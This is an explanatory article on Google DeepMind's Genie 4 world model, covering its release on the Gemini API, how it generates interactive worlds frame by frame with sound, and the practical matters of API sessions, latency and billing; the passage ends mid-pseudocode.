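# Genie 4 on the Gemini API: Google's world model for developers

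## What is Genie 4, and how did it reach developers?

Google opened Genie 4 to outside software developers on 19 November 2026. Genie 4 is a world model from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Given a written description or a picture, it generates an environment in video and sound that a person can move through and change as it is generated. Google's announcement, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026), invited developers to build interactive worlds with sound and real-time controls.

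Before 19 November, people outside Google had used its Genie models either as testers Google had chosen or through Project Genie, Google's web app for making and exploring worlds. Project Genie users can explore the worlds they make only inside that app. From 19 November, developers could write their own programs, such as game prototypes or tools for architects, that start a Genie 4 world, send it the user's key presses and show the result to the developers' own customers.

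The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described what such a program gets in *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), which draws on Google's blog and two technology outlets. A world can start from text, a reference image or both. The model returns continuous video in 720p, a modest high-definition format, with stereo sound including background noise, effects and characters' speech. The user steers with the keyboard and can type changes to the weather, lighting, objects or events. Google also added an interactive canvas and starter apps to Google AI Studio, its browser workspace for trying models and building on them, so developers can try Genie 4 before writing much code.

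An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands through which one program uses another, usually over the internet. The Gemini API is the service through which outside programs call Google's AI models and pay for their use. Developers reach Genie 4 through a part of it called the Interactions API, which Schmid, in *Interactions API*, calls Google's primary interface for its Gemini models and agents. A token is the unit in which Google counts and bills a model's input and output; each frame, or still image, that Genie 4 produces counts as 240 tokens. Frame rate is the number of frames shown per second. Genie 4's rate is 24, which gives the model an average of about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame. Latency is the delay between a user's input and its visible effect. According to 凤凰网, Google's guidance gives 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for a key press on a good connection, so roughly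 five to twelve frames pass before the view responds.

### What a world model is

A world model predicts how an environment will look and sound next, given what has happened so far and what the user does. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) likewise defines world models in terms of how an environment evolves and how actions affect it. Responding to actions separates a world model from a video generator such as Google's Veo, which takes a prompt and returns a clip. The viewer can pause the clip or ask for a different one, but cannot turn left at a street corner halfway through, because the clip already exists. Genie 4 makes each new frame only after the user has had a chance to act.

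Using Genie is rather like playing a video game, but the technology is different. A game engine, the software underneath most games, stores a world as objects with shapes and positions, along with rules for how they move, and computes what a camera at the player's position would see in each frame. A crate behind the player's back stays where it is because the engine keeps a record of it. Genie has no such record. Shlomi Fruchter, who leads the Genie work with Jack Parker-Holder, said in Google's *Ask a Techspert* interview that the model simulates everything "end to end, with no game engine running in the background". If the user bumps into a ball, it rolls because the model predicts that rolling comes next, without anyone having written a rule for it.

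This means nothing guarantees that the crate will still be there when the player looks back. Willison (2024), in *4th December 2024*, noted this problem in Oasis, a Minecraft-like world model that Decart and Etched released in late 2024. Whenever a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost track of the place and made up a new one. Genie 2, an earlier model in Google's line, could also add things unprompted. An outtake in *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) shows a ghost appearing in a garden while the player does nothing. In a conventional game, a developer would have had to put the ghost there. Willison called Genie 2 "effectively a game engine driven entirely by generative AI", which describes how it feels to play better than how it works.

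(Oasis also matters for the record. Anyone with a Chrome browser could try it in 2024, when Google had released Genie 2 only as research, so Genie 4 is not the first world model open to the public.)

A world model learns more like a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a comparison Fruchter makes in the Google interview. A language model is trained to predict the next word, and through that simple task it learns a representation of language that later supports conversation or mathematics. A world model is trained to predict what happens next after a sequence of actions, and Fruchter says it learns a representation of the world in the same way. It is harder to say how good that representation is. He describes the model as doing a good job when the result "looks realistic", which is a weaker standard than accuracy. The difference should matter to someone who wants to train a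 robot, though it may not matter to a filmmaker.

The term "world model" is older than Genie. In the same interview, Parker-Holder mentions that there are many historical papers on world models and credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the idea among developers.

### From Genie to Genie 4

Google DeepMind has announced four Genie models in under three years.

| Model | Announced | What it added |
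|---|---|---|
| Genie | Early 2024 | Playable 2D worlds, learned from video alone |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 3D worlds from a single image, with keyboard and mouse control |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Real-time interaction at 720p and 24 frames per second; text prompts that change the world mid-session |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Sound and speech; more natural human movement; Gemini models that help plan events |

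The first Genie learned from unlabelled video, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). The footage had no record of which buttons a player had pressed, so the model had to infer what counted as an action from the images alone. This matters because very little of the world's large supply of video comes with button presses recorded.

Genie 2 moved from flat worlds to three-dimensional ones. It could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most of the examples that Parker-Holder and colleagues showed last 10 to 20 seconds. It could also correctly render parts of a scene that had gone out of view and come back, which Oasis failed to do. The published samples came from the full model, but people could play live only with a distilled version, a faster model trained to imitate the full one. The distilled version produced worse pictures.

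Genie 3 closed much of that gap. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that it doubled the vertical resolution from 360 lines to 720. The abstract of *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the team's talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes it as the first general-purpose world model to allow real-time interaction at that resolution and 24 frames per second. Genie 3 also added what Google calls "promptable world events", which let users change the generated world by typing while it runs.

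Genie 4 has the same resolution and frame rate as Genie 3. In October, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, described its new features as native audio, more advanced physics, natural human motion and steering by Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, says that Gemini Omni, a model that creates video and other media, keeps appearances true to life, while other Gemini models do the reasoning that helps a scene stay consistent. The audio may be the clearest advance. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, notes that Genie 4 is Google's first real-time world model to generate audio, which includes characters talking to each other or reacting aloud to events.

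Whether Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for longer than Genie 3 is less clear. Gangwar reported that Genie 4 can do so for up to two minutes and called this double the limit of Genie 3. It is double the 60 seconds that Project Genie allowed at its launch, but DeepMind had said the Genie 3 model itself could run for several minutes before visible faults appeared, as Engadget reported at the time.

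### The staged release

Google expanded access gradually, starting in August 2025 when it gave Genie 3 to trusted testers it had selected from outside the company. Project Genie followed on 29 January 2026. Rivas and colleagues introduced it as an experimental research prototype for adults in the United States who subscribed to Google AI Ultra, the company's top consumer plan. Business accounts on the Ultra plan did not qualify.

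Project Genie combined Genie 3 with Gemini and Nano Banana Pro, Google's image model. A user described a character and a place, or uploaded a picture, and the image model drew a preview that the user could adjust before entering. The user also chose a first-person or third-person view and a way of moving, such as walking, driving or flying. Genie 3 generated the path ahead as the user moved. People could also rework worlds from a gallery and download videos of their explorations. Rivas and colleagues warned that characters could be hard to control and slow to respond, and that worlds might stray from the prompt or from real physics. This first public version also lacked promptable world events, the most striking ability in the August announcement.

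Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, again as a preview for trusted testers. Gangwar reported the next day that Google planned to release the model in the coming weeks to Ultra subscribers in Project Genie and to "early access partners" of the Gemini API and AI Studio.

The consumer release followed on 18 November, when *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced that eligible Ultra subscribers could use the model. Members of the cheaper AI Pro plan could join a waitlist. The Japanese news site らぼまる, in *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), quotes the post at some length and says users can "now" change a world by prompt mid-session. The 18 November update also added a Project Genie agent, which helps people build worlds, and a community gallery.

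Genie 3 stayed in the app. 凤凰网 reports that Google extended Genie 3 explorations to three minutes and added linked worlds and 360-degree panoramas. Genie 4 sessions through the API are shorter, with a limit of two minutes.

Google opened the API a day later, 23 days after the first announcement. Access was broader than the October plan had suggested. Developers on any paid tier could call the model, not just early-access partners, but there is no free tier.

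### What Google wants it for

Google DeepMind says Genie 4 can be used for filmmaking, interactive learning, spatial design, playful exploration and training AI agents, which are programs that pursue tasks by taking actions. 凤凰网 reports that the pitch to developers is narrower, covering prototyping interactive experiences, visualising spatial ideas, and training robots and agents.

Fruchter and Parker-Holder gave more concrete examples in their Google interview, which dates from the Genie 3 version of Project Genie. Parker-Holder imagined a teacher with 35 inattentive pupils who brings up ancient Rome on the board and asks the class who they should go and talk to. He also suggested that people could find out what a firefighter's work is like without danger. These were ideas about the future, but Fruchter said early testers were already exploring game ideas with Genie and filmmakers wanted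 to try out settings for their films. He called the technology's present state "pretty basic", but expects it to lead in time to a new medium somewhere between watching a film and playing a game.

A designer who wants a quick impression of a courtyard can accept a wrong detail, but the details in the lesson on Rome must be right. DeepMind lists the accurate depiction of real places among Genie 4's current limitations, though Parker-Holder said the model could be made more historically accurate for such a lesson.

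Genie's research aim came before its products. The 2024 announcement of Genie 2 was mostly about training agents, with creative work as an added benefit. The Genie 4 page lists film first and agents last, but Google DeepMind still describes the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments as "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can handle the whole range of tasks that people can.

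DeepMind built its early agents for particular settings such as chess and Go, but Rivas and colleagues argue that a general system has to cope with the variety of the real world. It therefore needs practice in a very large number of different situations. Parker-Holder says real-world practice is dangerous and expensive. There have never been enough rich simulated environments to replace it, a shortage that Parker-Holder and colleagues call the traditional bottleneck in training general agents that act in an environment. By this reasoning, a model that can generate a new world from a sentence would remove the shortage.

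This is Google's view of its own research. The part about shortage is easier to accept, because Genie 4 plainly can produce a great variety of worlds. But an agent that practises in a generated world also learns whatever the model gets wrong, and more worlds from the same model may only repeat the same mistakes. Whether the practice carries over to a real kitchen or warehouse depends on how accurate the model's predictions are.

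## How does Genie 4 generate a world in real time?

Genie 4 predicts a world one frame at a time. Suppose a developer's program opens a session (one continuous run of a generated world) with a sentence describing an empty rowing boat on a lily pond. The model turns the sentence into a first frame and matching sound. If the program also supplies a picture, the picture determines how the pond looks at the start. The user then holds down the key for moving forward. The model uses the description, the recent frames and the key press to predict what should come next, with the boat a little closer and the lily pads a little further apart. It adds the new frame to the history, takes in the latest input and predicts again. It does this 24 times for every second of play, even when the user does nothing, because the water still has to move.

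This is autoregressive generation, in which a model produces each new frame from earlier frames and inputs. Large language models generate text the same way, with each piece depending on earlier pieces (TechTalks, *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3*, 2025). Google's Genie 4 page mostly describes what the model can do. Google's fullest public explanation of the mechanism dates from Genie 3, so the best guides to how Genie 4 works are the older model and published research on similar systems.

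### Why a clip is easier

Genie 4 has to generate each frame without knowing whether the user will turn left or right next, and it cannot revise a frame once it has appeared on the user's screen. A video generator such as Veo has the whole request before it starts, so it can work on the first and last frames of a clip together, adjust one to suit the other, and take a minute to finish.

It also has very little time, with 921,600 pixels to fill every 42 milliseconds on average. The words "on average" matter here, because a system can produce a few frames together or keep a small reserve, so that one slow frame does not freeze the picture. Over any longer stretch it has to keep up. (The delay a user notices is longer than 42 milliseconds, since the key press and the video also have to cross the internet.)

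Fruchter, who now co-leads the Genie work, co-wrote a 2024 paper that shows one way to meet such a deadline. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues trained a model called GameNGen to imitate the shooting game Doom. GameNGen is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Image generators often take dozens of steps, but GameNGen took four, at about 10 milliseconds each, and needed another 10 milliseconds to turn the result into a full picture. That came to 50 milliseconds a frame, or 20 frames per second, on a single Google AI chip.

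Besides being fast, an autoregressive model has to cope with its own mistakes. If it draws a lamp post slightly bent, the bent post becomes part of the history, and the next frame has to follow from it. A small error can grow this way until the scene no longer makes sense. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, a page about Genie 3, says that a live world is harder to generate than an entire video because inaccuracies tend to increase the longer the world runs.

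In one test of GameNGen, the player stood still and the picture deteriorated badly after 20 to 30 frames, little more than a second of play. Valevski and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the past frames during training, which taught the model to correct flaws in those frames instead of copying them. Genie 4 must have some defence of this kind, since its worlds last far longer than a second, but Google's page for the model does not describe one.

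### How much the model can remember

Each time the model generates a frame, it has to take account of the previous ones, and that history keeps growing. PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) quotes Google describing this history as a "previously generated trajectory that grows with time". A two-minute session at 24 frames per second contains 2,880 frames. If the model had to process every earlier frame before producing the next one, each frame would take more work than the last, but the model would still have only 42 milliseconds to produce it.

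The usual approach is a rolling window, in which the model keeps a fixed number of recent frames and drops the oldest as each new one enters. This limits the computation per frame and also how far back the model can remember.

The window of past frames that world models use has become much longer. The first Genie used 16 frames. GameNGen used 64, a little over three seconds of play, which was enough for Doom's corridors because the ammunition count and the player's health stay on the screen. Google DeepMind says Genie 3 has a memory of up to a minute, which would be as many as 1,440 frames at 24 frames per second. A model could store those frames in compressed form, so we cannot tell from the frame count how much data it holds.

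Suppose a user knocks over a chair, leaves the room and comes back 40 seconds later. With a one-minute window, the model still has frames that show the chair on its side, and it can draw the chair that way again. If the user comes back after 90 seconds, those frames are gone. The opening description may mention a chair, but not that it fell over, so the model could easily draw it upright. If the user had glanced into the room halfway through, new frames of the fallen chair would have entered the window and kept it available for longer. But the model would then be copying its own redrawing of the chair, and details can change a little with each copy.

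This also explains why Genie 3 can keep an environment largely consistent for several minutes but retains specific changes for only up to a minute, according to *Create your own worlds*. The general look of a place persists because every recent frame contains it. A specific change, such as the fallen chair, is lost once no frame in the window shows it.

Google DeepMind's page for Genie 4 gives no length for the new model's memory. API sessions can last two minutes, so if the memory is still about a minute long, the second half of a full session runs without any direct record of how the world looked at the start.

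### Why there is no scene to save

Other ways of generating a place that people can explore do store the place itself. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a small neural network that engineers fit to photographs of a single scene and that gives the colour and density at any point in it. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a very large number of soft coloured blobs in space. In both cases the finished scene is a file, so a user can close it, open it a week later and find everything in the same position.

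However, these scenes are usually still. Rivas and colleagues contrast such "static 3D snapshots" with Genie 3, which also simulates what happens in a place. Google DeepMind makes the same comparison and says Genie 3's worlds are more dynamic and detailed because the model generates them frame by frame. For a boat to leave a wake in a NeRF of a pond, the NeRF would normally need an added model of how water moves. Genie generates the boat and its wake in the same prediction.

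A Genie 4 session therefore produces no level file or 3D model that a developer could load into a game engine. The developer can keep the video, the prompts and the record of what the user did. Running the same prompt again should produce a similar pond, but the method doesn't ensure that it will be the same one. Since the API accepts reference images, a saved frame could serve as the opening picture for a new session. That would bring back whatever was in view, but the model would have to generate what was behind the camera again.

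### How the first Genie learned its controls

The first Genie's main contribution was a way to infer controls from video with no record of key presses. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues describe the method in *Genie: Generative Interactive Environments* (2024). They began with more than 200,000 hours of gaming videos from the internet and kept only about 30,000 hours of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across the screen, because a smaller, cleaner collection gave better results.

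The system had three parts:

- The **video tokenizer** compressed each frame into a grid of codes drawn from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model breaks text into pieces. (These codes are internal to the model and need not correspond to the tokens for which Google bills Genie 4 users.)
- The **latent action model** worked out what the player had probably done between one frame and the next.
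- The **dynamics model** predicted the codes for the next frame from the earlier frames and the action.

The latent action model infers actions that are hidden in the data, which is what "latent" means. During training, it received the past frames and the next one, and summarized the difference by choosing one of eight codes. A second network then tried to rebuild the next frame from the past frames and that code. Eight codes are far too few to describe a picture, so the code was useful only if it carried information that could not be predicted from the past frames. Those frames already show the platforms, the background and the character's costume. The main thing they don't show is whether the player will run left, run right or jump, so the codes came to stand for those moves without anyone labelling them.

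When someone played the finished system, the code they chose replaced the inferred one. The codes had no labels such as "jump", so a new player had to try all eight to see what each did. Bruce and colleagues found that the codes kept their meanings from one world to another, so players could use them as buttons.

This first Genie had about 11 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and most of them were in the dynamics model. According to the Wikipedia article *Genie (world model)*, it ran at one frame per second, which is much too slow for normal play.

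*Like 2021 with LLMs*, heise online's interview with Parker-Holder and Rivas, still describes Genie as a model that learns what each button press does. That description doesn't establish whether Genie 4 discovers its actions from unlabelled video. Developers now get keyboard controls with fixed meanings, so Google must have either connected those keys to what the model learned or trained it on footage labelled with key presses.

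### What Genie 2 and Genie 3 changed

Genie 2 generated images differently. *Game Worlds on Tap*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as a latent diffusion model. Like GameNGen, it removed noise in steps. It worked on a compressed version of each frame, which takes far less computation than processing every pixel. Keyboard and mouse controls replaced the eight unnamed codes.

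Genie 3 was the first in the series to combine live play with a long memory. *Genie (world model)* reports that memory increased from ten seconds in Genie 2 to one minute in Genie 3. *Create your own worlds* gives Genie 3's speed as 20 to 24 frames per second, which suggests that it did not always reach the top speed. Genie 3 also accepted text instructions mid-session, so the generator now had to combine recent frames, the user's movements and text, which could conflict. For example, the recent frames might show sunshine while a new instruction called for rain and the user was walking indoors.

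### What the Gemini models do

Genie 4 adds other Google models to this process. Google says Gemini Omni "anchors" the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, which could describe several arrangements. Google may have adapted Omni's trained network to respond to controls, used Omni's videos as training material, or set Omni to run alongside Genie 4 during a session. Deutscher (2026), in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*, writes that Genie 4 relies on Omni to make its visual assets realistic, which sounds most like two models running side by side.

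But a separate video generator would struggle to correct every frame within 42 milliseconds, so adapting Omni seems more plausible. Genie's sound is slight evidence for this. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Omni Flash で動画を生成、編集する*, describes a fast version of Omni that processes text, images, audio and video together. Genie gained sound in the same generation in which Google began to build it on Omni. This would make sense if Genie 4 inherited its audio capability from the larger model, but the timing alone does not prove it.

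Press reports disagree about the role of another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google designed for low-cost reasoning. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) calls it the engine that Genie 4 runs on. Deutscher says it makes the frames consistent with one another. Gangwar describes it as a guiding agent that breaks a complicated request into steps and monitors the scene to keep the steps on track.

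Gangwar's version fits Google's own words best. Deutscher quotes Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, who wrote that Gemini "continuously observes the scene", divides goals into steps and reviews incoming frames to verify that each step succeeded. By that description, Gemini plans and checks while Genie 4 draws the pictures. Gemini can still help with consistency, because it can detect that something failed to happen and request it again. The outlets that name Flash were all covering the same October announcement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page refers only to "other Gemini models", so Google could use a different one in the API.

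One scene on that page shows a magician beside a table, with a live peacock in an open box. If a user typed an instruction to make the bird vanish, Gemini might divide the trick into covering the box, waving a wand and pulling the cloth away to show the box empty. It would wait until the frames showed the cloth in place before starting the wand step. If the user interrupted to ask for a second peacock, Gemini would have to change the plan.

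The plan probably reaches Genie 4 as text. In Google's robotics experiments, Gemini 4 Argon, a larger reasoning model, writes the steps of a task and passes them to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. *拉爆游戏引擎*, a Chinese technical analysis from Leiphone, explains why this is difficult. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot called Apollo plays checkers. A new caption with an instruction to move a piece has to change what the arm and that piece do next without disturbing the other pieces, and the arm must continue from its current grip.

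The two models also work at different speeds. Genie 4 cannot pause while Gemini produces an instruction, so the world changes in the meantime. In Leiphone's example, a motorcycle approaching a red light may already be in the junction by the time Gemini has detected the light and sent an instruction to slow down. Leiphone suggests that engineers could timestamp each instruction and discard any that arrive too late, but it does not know whether Google does this.

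Leiphone's more serious objection is that Gemini checks for success by looking at frames that Genie 4 generated in response to Gemini's own instruction. If the instruction is for the robot to pick up the piece, Genie 4 may show it doing so even from a position in which a real robot would miss, and Gemini would then approve the result. This hardly matters for the magician, where the goal is only a convincing picture of an empty box, but it matters much more when someone wants to know whether an action would have worked.

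Google expects to take the combination further. Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a briefing in which research director Tejas Kulkarni predicted "hybrid world models", where Gemini writes code as well as text and Genie takes it as input in real time. Code could supply some of the permanence that a window of frames lacks, because a program can indefinitely store the fact that a door is locked. The frames would still have to match that record, and Leiphone notes the case in which the door is closed in the record but open in the picture.

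### How the sound fits in

Google describes the audio as native, meaning that it is generated with the world rather than added afterwards. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's notices to developers, describes the output as synchronized video and audio. Gangwar adds that background noise appears even if the user doesn't ask for it. Users can also request specific sounds. For example, Google's prompt for an underwater scene with two axolotls ends with a request for bubbling and gentle currents.

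Sound has to meet the same deadline as the picture, and gaps in it are easier to notice. At 48,000 samples per second, a common rate for digital audio, each video frame spans 2,000 samples of sound. A gap of even a few milliseconds can produce an audible click. The sound also has to match events on the screen, so that a crash is heard when the objects collide. Leiphone points out that if the picture and sound are generated at different rhythms, the system needs a way to pass the timing of events between them.

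Speech extends the problem over many frames. A sentence may last four seconds, or 96 frames, and a character who is halfway through it must finish in the same voice even if the user has turned away or made it start snowing. The model therefore needs a history of the speech it has generated as well as the images. Google DeepMind lists the accuracy of real-time audio among the areas that still need work.

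### What Google has not disclosed

Google DeepMind's page for Genie 4 does not give the model's size, its training data or the design of each part, all of which the paper on the first Genie included. It does not name the hardware either. Two days after the October announcement, Leiphone reported that DeepMind had not published the full network design, how captions enter the generator or how Genie 4 and Gemini are scheduled together. Leiphone's author makes clear that much of the article's account is therefore informed conjecture.

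Few developers need to know the number of parameters, but the other missing details matter more. Knowing the training data would help them judge where the model is likely to be reliable, because a model trained on thousands of hours of skiing footage and very little laboratory work should predict a ski slope better than a pipette. Knowing the hardware would show how much computing power one user takes up for two minutes, and so how far the price could fall. Game designers would find the length of the memory most useful, because they have to decide whether a player can leave a key in one room and find it there later.

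## What can a program send to Genie 4, and what comes back?

Google's computers generate the video and sound in a Genie 4 session. The user's device only has to play them and send back key presses and typed instructions.

Google's announcement confirms the 720p picture, native audio and real-time controls. The delays, network limit and server location come second-hand from 凤凰网, which took them from Unite.AI, a technology site that cites Google's implementation guide. Any developer with an account can measure the delays.

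### Connecting to the model

Google launched the Interactions API as a beta in December 2025. The interface it replaced still works but will not get new agent features, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*.

A program starts every exchange with a call named `create`, which contains an input and a model identifier, the exact name of the model to run. The program also attaches an API key, a secret string from Google AI Studio that identifies the customer. Schmid mentions code libraries for Python and JavaScript, and Google's *Gemini API* reference also has examples in Java and as plain web requests.

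凤凰网 does not give Genie 4's identifier, and it can't be guessed reliably because Google's names follow no single pattern. Google's release notes list the image model Nano Banana 2 as `gemini-3.1-flash-image` and its successor, Nano Banana 2.1, as `gemini-nano-banana-2.1`. Copying the name from AI Studio is safer than assuming that `genie-4` will work.

The type of connection is also unclear. A Genie 4 user presses keys while the video is arriving, so data has to travel both ways at once. With most models, a program sends one web request and gets one reply, which it can ask to receive in pieces. HexDocs' *Gemini.APIs.Interactions*, the manual for a client library in the Elixir programming language, shows those pieces arriving as server-sent events, a format in which messages travel only from the server to the program.

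Google's *Live API* reference describes the existing connection to its voice models as a WebSocket, which stays open so that either side can send a message at any time. Genie 4 could also use a WebSocket, or it could use WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in a browser. A WebSocket delivers everything in order, so on a bad network one lost piece of data holds up all the frames behind it, whereas WebRTC can skip the damaged frame.

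(Developers should also be careful with old examples. Google changed the format of requests and responses in May 2026 and scheduled the old format for removal in June. Code from the beta that looks for results under `outputs` will fail, because they now arrive as `steps`. AI coding assistants may repeat the old pattern, and Google's guide to the Interactions API explains how to connect them to the current documentation.)

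### Starting a world

The opening text describes a place and, if the user will have a visible body, a character. If the program sends only text, the model invents every detail the text leaves out, such as the colour of the front door. If it also sends an image, the text can focus on what the image can't show, such as how the place sounds or what is around the corner.

In the general API, a program can include an image's data in the request, upload the file beforehand, or give a public link to it, according to Google's guide from the beta. Google raised the file size limit to 100 megabytes in January 2026, which should be far more than one picture for a 720p world needs.

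API developers have to design their own starting screen, but Google's consumer app shows which choices users might want. Users can describe a place, pick a location from Street View, Google's collection of street photographs, or roll the dice for a surprise, according to *Get started with Project Genie*, a help page from before Genie 4. 凤凰网 lists only text and images as ways to begin with the API, so an app that starts on a real street would need its own photograph of that street.

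### Steering and changing the world

Once the world is running, the user controls it with keys and text. In Project Genie, the W, A, S and D keys move the character, the spacebar makes it jump or rise, and the arrow keys turn the camera. The API also takes keyboard input, though 凤凰网 doesn't list the keys. A developer could presumably translate other controls into key presses, so that a thumb on a phone screen counts as holding down W. This would lose some precision, because a key is either up or down and can't reproduce the slow walk a player gets by pushing a gamepad stick halfway.

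Typed instructions can change the weather, lighting, objects and events. They can also add new characters and move the camera, according to Google DeepMind's product page. Either the user or the program can supply the instructions. In a driving lesson, for example, the program could send an instruction for fog after 30 seconds, and the learner would only see the fog roll in.

### What comes back

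Genie 4's video is always 16:9 widescreen. Kárník (2026) gives the resolution as 720p and the frame rate as 24 frames per second in *To musíte vyzkoušet*, a report for the Czech site Svět Androida. Google adds an invisible watermark. Uncompressed, the video alone would take about 530 megabits per second, more than many home connections can carry, so Google has to compress each frame before sending it, and the user's device has to decompress it.

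Picture and sound are the only outputs that 凤凰网 describes. This may surprise a developer who is used to a game engine, which can notify the program when the player touches a door. Genie 4 has no stored scene to consult, so it can't supply such notices, coordinates or a list of objects. If a treasure hunt is supposed to end when the player finds the chest, some other piece of software has to watch the video and decide whether the chest is in view. Another Gemini model could do that, but the developer would pay for both models and the verdict would come some time after the frame. (Google's price list for Genie 4 includes a rate for text output, so the model may return some text as well. 凤凰网 doesn't explain what it would contain.)

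### What Genie 4 does not offer

Developers cannot choose a portrait format or a different frame rate. These limits come from Genie 4, not the API. Google's beta guide lists ten aspect ratios for an image model, including portrait, and Google's video generator Omni Flash can return clips at resolutions from 360p to 4K through the same interface.

A phone app could crop each frame to an upright 9:16 strip from the middle. But a strip cut from a 720p picture is only 405 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of the picture is lost, including anything at the edges that the user was meant to notice. The developer would still pay for the whole frame. Dropping every second frame to get 12 per second wouldn't save money either, because Genie 4 would already have generated them all.

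Genie 4 also doesn't accept live audio or video, so a user can't talk to a character through a microphone, even though the character can speak. A program could work around this for speech by using Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live, which Google released in August 2026. It turns speech into text while the person is still talking, and the program could pass that text to Genie 4 as an instruction. The reply would be slow for a conversation, because transcription adds to the usual wait for a typed instruction.

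Finally, Genie 4 lacks search grounding, which lets a model look things up on the web and base its output on what it finds. It can draw only on its training and what the program sends. A request for the car that won last Sunday's race would produce a plausible racing car, not necessarily the winner. A developer who needs the right car could send a photograph, or first ask a Gemini model with search to write the description.

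### How long the user waits

On a good connection, a typed instruction takes about 1 to 2 seconds to show, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for a key press. At 50 kilometres an hour, a simulated car would travel three to seven metres after the user pressed a key to steer before it began to turn. If the user typed a request for a deer on the road, the car would travel 14 to 28 metres before the deer appeared.

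Conventional games usually respond in about a tenth of a second. Genie 4's delay matters little to someone walking through a building, but it would spoil a game that depends on quick reactions.

A key press has to reach the data centre and wait for the next frame to begin before it can affect anything. Google's servers then compress that frame and send it back, and the user's device unpacks and displays it. Typed instructions follow the same route but take longer, probably because a Gemini model interprets them and plans the change before Genie 4 receives anything. Keys are better for anything that needs good timing. Typed instructions work better if they will still make sense two seconds later. "A deer beside the road ahead" is safer than "a deer beside that tree", because the car may already have passed the tree.

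According to guidance reported by 凤凰网, control stutters noticeably when the network round trip is longer than 150 milliseconds, or about three and a half frames at 24 frames per second. The round trip is the time it takes a message to reach the server and the answer to return.

Genie 4 does not wait for the user's input, so delays make the view hard to control. Suppose someone holds the left arrow to look at a doorway and lets go when the door is in the centre of the screen. The picture they see is already old, and the model keeps turning the view until the key release reaches the server. The user sees the view overshoot and taps the right arrow, but that correction also arrives late. As a result, the view swings back and forth even if every frame arrives on time.

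Frames often don't arrive on time. Data tends to arrive less regularly over long routes, so several frames may come together after a gap. The user's device can hold a few frames in reserve to smooth this out, which adds delay, or show each frame as it arrives and let the picture freeze now and then. 凤凰网 reports the threshold without explaining it, but these two effects would be enough to account for it.

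### Why the servers' location matters

Google runs Genie 4 only from data centres in the United States, possibly because it has the necessary hardware in only a few places so far. 凤凰网 attributes this to the 150-millisecond limit, which seems backwards, since a limit on delay is a reason to put servers close to users everywhere. The limit is a problem for people elsewhere because all the servers are in one country.

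Distance sets a minimum round-trip time. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so every 1,000 kilometres between user and server adds at least 10 milliseconds. If the server is in New York, the minimum is about 56 milliseconds for users in London, 5,600 kilometres away, and about 125 milliseconds for users in Mumbai, 12,500 kilometres away. Detours and equipment along the route add further delay. London's minimum leaves some room for that, so users there could well have a smooth session, but users in Mumbai probably could not, however fast their broadband is.

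The developer's own server can make this worse. Anyone can copy an API key out of a web page, so developers commonly keep the key on their own server and send all traffic through it. If that server is in Frankfurt and the user is in Chicago, each key press crosses the Atlantic twice before it reaches Google, and the resulting video crosses it twice more. The session would stutter even though the user and Google's data centre are both in the United States. The developer's server should therefore be in the United States too, at least for American users.

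### Ending a session

Closing the web page or losing the connection does not end the session. The world runs on Google's servers, and the page only displays it and collects key presses. On the server side, a closed page may be hard to distinguish from a connection that will return in a few seconds.

The Interactions API also lets work continue without a connection. A program can start a long task in the background, disconnect, and later use the exchange's ID to ask for the result. This is convenient for a research agent that needs several minutes to write a report. But if a program disconnects from Genie 4, the developer pays for frames that nobody sees, presumably until the session reaches its two-minute limit.

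To stop sooner, the program has to call `complete()` or `cancel()`. Either one ends the generation and the billing, according to 凤凰网, which does not say how they differ. Google's guide to the general API lists "completed" as the state of a background task that finished and "cancelled" as the state of one that stopped early. By analogy, `complete()` would suit a session whose user has seen enough, and `cancel()` one that the program has to abandon.

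It is safer for the developer's server to cancel the session than for the page to do it, because a browser may close before the page's request is sent, and a phone with a dead battery sends nothing. The page could send the server a short signal every few seconds, and the server would cancel the session when the signals stop. In the general API, `cancel` takes the ID of a background exchange, according to HexDocs, so the server should store the ID as soon as the session starts.

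Users cannot re-enter a Genie 4 session once it has ended, 凤凰网 reports. In a chat, by contrast, a program can send the ID of an earlier exchange and continue the conversation from there, even the next day.

### An example session

Suppose an architect wants a client to walk through the planned courtyard of a library. The architect has a drawing of the courtyard and writes a few sentences about the materials, the planting and the sound of a fountain. In outline, the program would look like this:

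```
client = genai.Client()

client.interactions.create(
    model = <identifier copied from AI Studio>,
    input = <description of the courtyard, and the drawing>
)

while the client is exploring:
    show the incoming video and play the sound
    pass on the keys that the client is pressing
    pass on any instruction that the client has typed

if the client clicks "Finish":
    complete()
if the page closes or the connection fails:
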